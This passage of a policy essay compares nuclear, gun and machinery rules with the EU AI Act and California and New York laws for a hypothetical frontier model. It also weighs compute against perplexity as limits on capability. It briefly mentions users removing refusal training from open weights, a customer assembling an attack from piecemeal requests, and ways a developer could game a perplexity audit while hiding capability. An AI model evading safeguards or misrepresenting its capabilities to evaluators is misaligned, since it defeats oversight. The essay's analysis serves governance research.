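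Developers would probably keep offering hosted general-purpose models even under strict liability, because they can block some misuse and spread the cost of insurance over millions of customers. They would be more likely to stop supporting uses with a lot of risk and little revenue, such as free access to advanced biology tools for students.

Open-weight developers have no such customers to share the cost. They could still publish under a rule based on reasonable care, by first testing the model and removing dangerous material from its training data, but not under a strict rule. The Future of Life Institute's separate product-liability bill treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably". Users are now widely known to strip out refusal training, so a court might well call that foreseeable and hold the original developer responsible.

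Strict liability limited to catastrophes would have little effect on small open models, because they can't do enough damage. It would probably stop any American company with money to lose from releasing open-weight frontier models. Whether that makes the public safer depends partly on China, which produces several of the best open-weight models. American victims would struggle to collect a judgment there. If Leo had run Z.ai's model on his own computer, the victims might not even learn which model he had used, whereas the developer of a hosted model would have a record of everything he asked.

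## One AI model under three sets of rules, and under today's AI laws

Suppose a Californian company called Larkfield trains a frontier model called Heron using 8 × 10^25 operations, enough to keep about 31,000 H100 chips busy for 100 days. Heron is very good at programming and can answer a wide range of biology questions. Larkfield trains it to refuse dangerous requests, adds a classifier, and sells access through its own servers. Over the next year, Larkfield improves Heron with another 3 × 10^25 operations of training, then publishes the weights.

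Three hypothetical regulators could oversee Heron. The first has the powers of a nuclear regulator, and can inspect chips as the IAEA inspects uranium and license Heron as if it were a reactor. The second applies American gun law. The third applies the EU's machinery rules at home and performance limits to exports.

### Training and sale

The nuclear regulator starts work before Heron exists. Larkfield has to declare its chips and let inspectors count them, and it needs a permit for the training run. If the chips keep reliable logs, inspectors can also tell how much training has taken place. They learn nothing about chips at undeclared sites, and very little about what Heron will be able to do.

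Gun law requires less at this stage. An American gun maker needs a federal licence, puts a serial number on each gun and keeps records. But Congress barred the agency that regulates consumer products from regulating guns, so no federal safety regulator tests new designs. Larkfield would register as a maker, and no regulator would check what Heron could do. Machinery law is stricter. Larkfield would have to look for hazards while designing Heron, reduce them and keep the results on file for officials. But machinery law addresses accidents and predictable carelessness, so the file might cover bad medical advice and leave out malware.

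Once Heron goes on sale, only the gun regulator is concerned with who buys it. Each customer has to pass a background check, and under Australian rules would also need a good reason for wanting access. This stops people with a bad record, but not a first-time attacker or someone using a friend's account. The nuclear regulator makes Larkfield get an operating licence but requires nothing of its customers, just as nobody needs a licence to buy electricity from a nuclear power station.

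The machine-tool regulator lets Larkfield sell to anyone in the country. Its performance limits on exports apply to goods that cross a border, but Heron stays on Larkfield's servers while a customer abroad uses it. Without a rule for remote access, the regulator would not monitor sales to customers abroad.

### Use and release

Suppose a customer spends several weeks asking Heron for the separate pieces of an attack on a hospital. Under the nuclear rules, inspectors check the servers, the security and the shutdown procedure, so they would learn about this customer only if Larkfield noticed and reported the requests. Under both gun law and machinery law, the police would investigate after the attack. Machinery law would also require Larkfield to correct any dangerous fault found in Heron and tell the authorities about it.

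None of the three regulators makes Larkfield watch what its customers do, because sellers in the older industries couldn't have watched theirs. Banks are a better precedent for a company that sees every request, since the law makes them look for and report suspicious payments.

The nuclear regulator would forbid Heron's release and would also have to prevent theft of its weights. Plutonium-style accounting would be useless against theft, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. The records of opening stock, shipments and closing stock would show no material unaccounted for.

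The gun regulator could treat every download as a sale and check each person, but the checks would fail as soon as one approved person reposted the file. The machine-tool regulator would have to apply any export limit before publication, because publishing makes Heron available in every country at once. American export law mostly does not restrict freely published software. At home, Larkfield could publish Heron with a list of warnings, and nobody would know who was running it or whether they had removed its refusals.

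### The five questions answered

| | Guns | Machine tools | Nuclear weapons | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a scarce, detectable input? | No | Not for ordinary machines | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Chips for training, but fewer each year | The same for training, but very little for running one copy |
| Can anyone recall a copy? | Yes, one at a time | Yes, but rarely after export | Yes, if the state that has it agrees | Yes, the company can switch it off | No |
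| How much harm can one user do? | Dozens of deaths | Little without skill and other equipment | Hundreds of thousands of deaths | Possibly a great deal, if the restrictions fail | Possibly a great deal, since users can remove the restrictions |
| Does wide possession help defence as much as attack? | Probably not | Rarely matters | No | Perhaps for software flaws, but not for pandemics | The same, but attackers are harder to stop |
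| Can anyone tell harmful use from harmless use, and where? | Rarely before a shooting | Sometimes, from the part or the customer | Largely, from the enrichment level at the plant | Often, from requests on the company's servers | Rarely |

The two kinds of AI model differ most in whether they can be recalled. Guns, machine tools and nuclear weapons can all be recalled in some form, so comparing Heron to them exaggerates what a regulator could do after its release. Before the release, the comparison understates what a regulator could do, because Larkfield can switch Heron off faster than police can collect guns.

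The answers about harm depend on the model. A model much weaker than Heron might be no more dangerous than a lathe, and then the lack of a recall would hardly matter.

### The EU AI Act

The strictest law Heron would actually face is the EU's AI Act. It defines a general-purpose model partly as one that "displays significant generality", a passage quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026). Developers of such models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

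The Act presumes that any model trained on more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk", which brings further duties. Heron would pass that threshold on the thirteenth day of its hundred-day run. Larkfield would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of Heron reaching the threshold, or of learning that Heron would reach it. Larkfield would also have to test Heron, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it found, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

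The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield's turnover were €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million. But Larkfield wouldn't need permission to launch Heron, as it would to operate a reactor, so the burden of proof falls mostly on the Commission.

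Publishing the weights would not free Larkfield from these duties. The Act excuses developers of open models from some of the paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk. The Commission can also order a recall. A manufacturer can take back a faulty lathe, but Larkfield could only take down its own copy of Heron, not the copies others had downloaded.

Most people who modify Heron afterwards would not take on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model takes on those duties if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron, that threshold is roughly 3 × 10^25 operations. Removing its refusals would take a tiny fraction of that.

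### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, came into force in January 2026. It covers models trained on more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training by the same developer. Heron launches below the threshold, so for a year California requires nothing specific to it. The extra training brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the law's duties begin around the time Larkfield publishes the weights.

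At that point Larkfield would have to publish a report on Heron. Because its revenue is above $500 million, it would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. It would have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Nobody has to approve the release, and Larkfield could publish the report and the weights on the same day.

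New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would bring it close to California's law, and the ban was dropped. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups both laws with one that Illinois passed in early 2026 and describes them as transparency legislation.

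Congress has passed no general law on frontier models and has not overridden state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. There is also a White House accord on superintelligence, under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices, according to a Sam Altman post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Larkfield would therefore be regulated mainly by the EU and California.

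### Ten to the twenty-sixth

Heron's position just under the Californian threshold is realistic. In December Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10^26 operations in a training run, and many had used far fewer. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some may still pass the threshold once later training is counted. But lawmakers chose the threshold to pick out the most powerful models, and less than a year after the law took effect, it misses at least some of them.

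The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has lasted better. The Commission can change it without a new law, and can apply the rules to a dangerous model below it. California's technology department will recommend updates every year from 2027, but legislators have to pass them.

Some critics think no number would work. Good Science Project's *Regulating “AI” Is Confusing* (2024) calls both figures arbitrary and compares them to policing wire fraud by the electricity an office building uses. It notes that one of Meta's Llama models had already used 3.8 × 10^25 operations without any sign of being catastrophic. This would be a strong objection if the threshold decided which models were dangerous. In the EU it mostly decides which developers have to test their models and report the results, much as a tax office may audit large companies more often without treating their size as evidence of wrongdoing.

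Wang and colleagues make a more careful objection. General-purpose models have so many uses that they share only technical properties such as compute, which are easy to measure but often poor indicators of harm. Rules based on these properties end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would rather regulate particular uses, such as hiring, lending, legal drafting and children's stories. That works well when an employer or a bank uses the model, because the regulator can find the organization and the organization has a reputation to protect. Someone who uses Heron to make a pathogen will ignore any rule on use, so the regulator also needs some power over Larkfield.

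### What the drafters borrowed

Today's AI laws resemble the older regimes in several ways, though similar rules can have different origins, and the drafters gave other reasons for most of these features. The compute thresholds are like the export limits on machine tools, the incident reports are like those in nuclear power, and the duty to guard the weights is a little like the rules for storing guns.

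The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act placed it within the "New Legislative Framework", the EU's common system for rules on products such as toys, lifts and machinery. The Act adopted that system's main parts, including the manufacturer's duty to check a product before sale, technical standards and the CE mark. Its list of related product laws began with the Machinery Directive. So one of the three analogies did shape an AI law, though only through the half of machine-tool law that protects operators from injury.

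The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later and kept product-safety terms such as "placing on the market" and "recall". The compute threshold has no equivalent in the rules for toys or lifts. The Act's introduction justifies the threshold as a rough indicator of what a model can do, without citing export controls, so its similarity to a machine-tool list may be a coincidence.

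SB 53 followed the advice of experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Their report drew historical lessons from the early internet, tobacco and the energy industry. Their draft mentioned nuclear weapons only to argue that people can predict some harms before they happen, which is a reason to act early but doesn't support using inspectors. Hochul announced that New York was building on California's law.

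Amodei's essay argues that the best analogies for AI for now are cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposes something like the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Amodei adds that the most powerful models may later be more like nuclear material and need tougher rules.

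Under this plan, a tester would examine Heron before anyone could use it, which neither the EU nor California requires. The power to reverse a release would work while Heron was only on Larkfield's servers. It would no longer work once Larkfield published the weights a year later, so the decision to publish them would need a separate test.

### A limit on capability

A regulator that could measure capability directly would not need compute as a rough guide. OpenAI proposed a way to do this in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's own measurements and argued that all developers should use the same measure. Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to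 show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each one.

Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

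Their yardstick, perplexity, comes from the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Testers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each word or piece of a word that came next. For n pieces with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

If the probabilities for three pieces were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss would be about 1.39 and the perplexity 4. This means the model's average uncertainty would equal that of a choice among four equally likely options. Lower is better for both measures.

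Perplexity has one big advantage over compute. If Larkfield found a way to train an equally good model with half the chips, the model's training compute would fall but its perplexity would stay the same, so a perplexity limit would still apply to it. Mowshowitz quotes someone at METR, a research organisation that assesses AI risks, who prefers perplexity to compute for roughly this reason.

### Kaplan's reply

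Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Much of a model's skill at programming and science comes from that stage.

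The clearest evidence concerns four OpenAI models. The figures below come from *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese blog post about Kaplan's reply. The scores are from Anthropic's composite capability index, where higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

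A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

The same problem would arise with Heron. If its extra year of training were all reinforcement learning, its pretraining loss would not change, however much more capable it became. California's compute threshold is crude, but it would reflect the extra training. Each measure catches something the other misses, which is a good reason to use both.

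According to Lorica's summary in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own risks of misbehaviour. They could use the waiting time to find better training methods too. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes a similar point about methods that companies discover but don't yet use. When the limit loosened, or one company broke it, progress could jump, much as a country with idle centrifuges could quickly start enriching uranium.

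### Kilograms, micrometres and perplexity

Two inspectors who weigh the same plutonium, or two engineers who test the same lathe, should get nearly the same answer, but this isn't yet true of perplexity. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). OpenAI uses its own internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026).

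How a model divides up text also affects its loss. If the total in the formula is 100 and one model divides the text into 50 pieces, its loss is 2.0. A model that predicts the same text equally well but divides it into 40 pieces has a loss of 2.5.

These problems look fixable. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts. The body would have to keep the texts secret, or companies could train on them. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove the difference in the example.

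Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but there are probably subtler ones. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. A machine-tool maker can also design a product to fall just outside a limit, but the machine is then less accurate, whereas Larkfield could make Heron's score worse without making Heron any less capable.

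The deeper difference is that engineers know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs and how accurate a centrifuge rotor has to be, but nobody knows how low a model's loss must be before it can help design a pathogen. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Anthropic's capability index does include the effects of reinforcement learning, but nobody can say which abilities a model gains between a score of 149 and 150.

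AI has no measure as good as kilograms of plutonium or micrometres of accuracy. Compute comes closest because outsiders can check it, but its link to capability keeps changing. Perplexity tracks one part of capability better but is easier to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could improve a flawed standard over time. That seems right for a temporary brake, but a perplexity limit would be a poor basis for a permanent law with large fines, since a company could dispute the measurement for years.

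Other measures might show danger more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides up its compute. Outsiders would need access to the company to measure any of these. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to what its own risk teams have.

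METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gives an idea of how far such access goes now. The assessors saw confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed from the report most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they relied on the removed evidence. The IAEA also protects commercial secrets, but it doesn't let a country under inspection edit its report.
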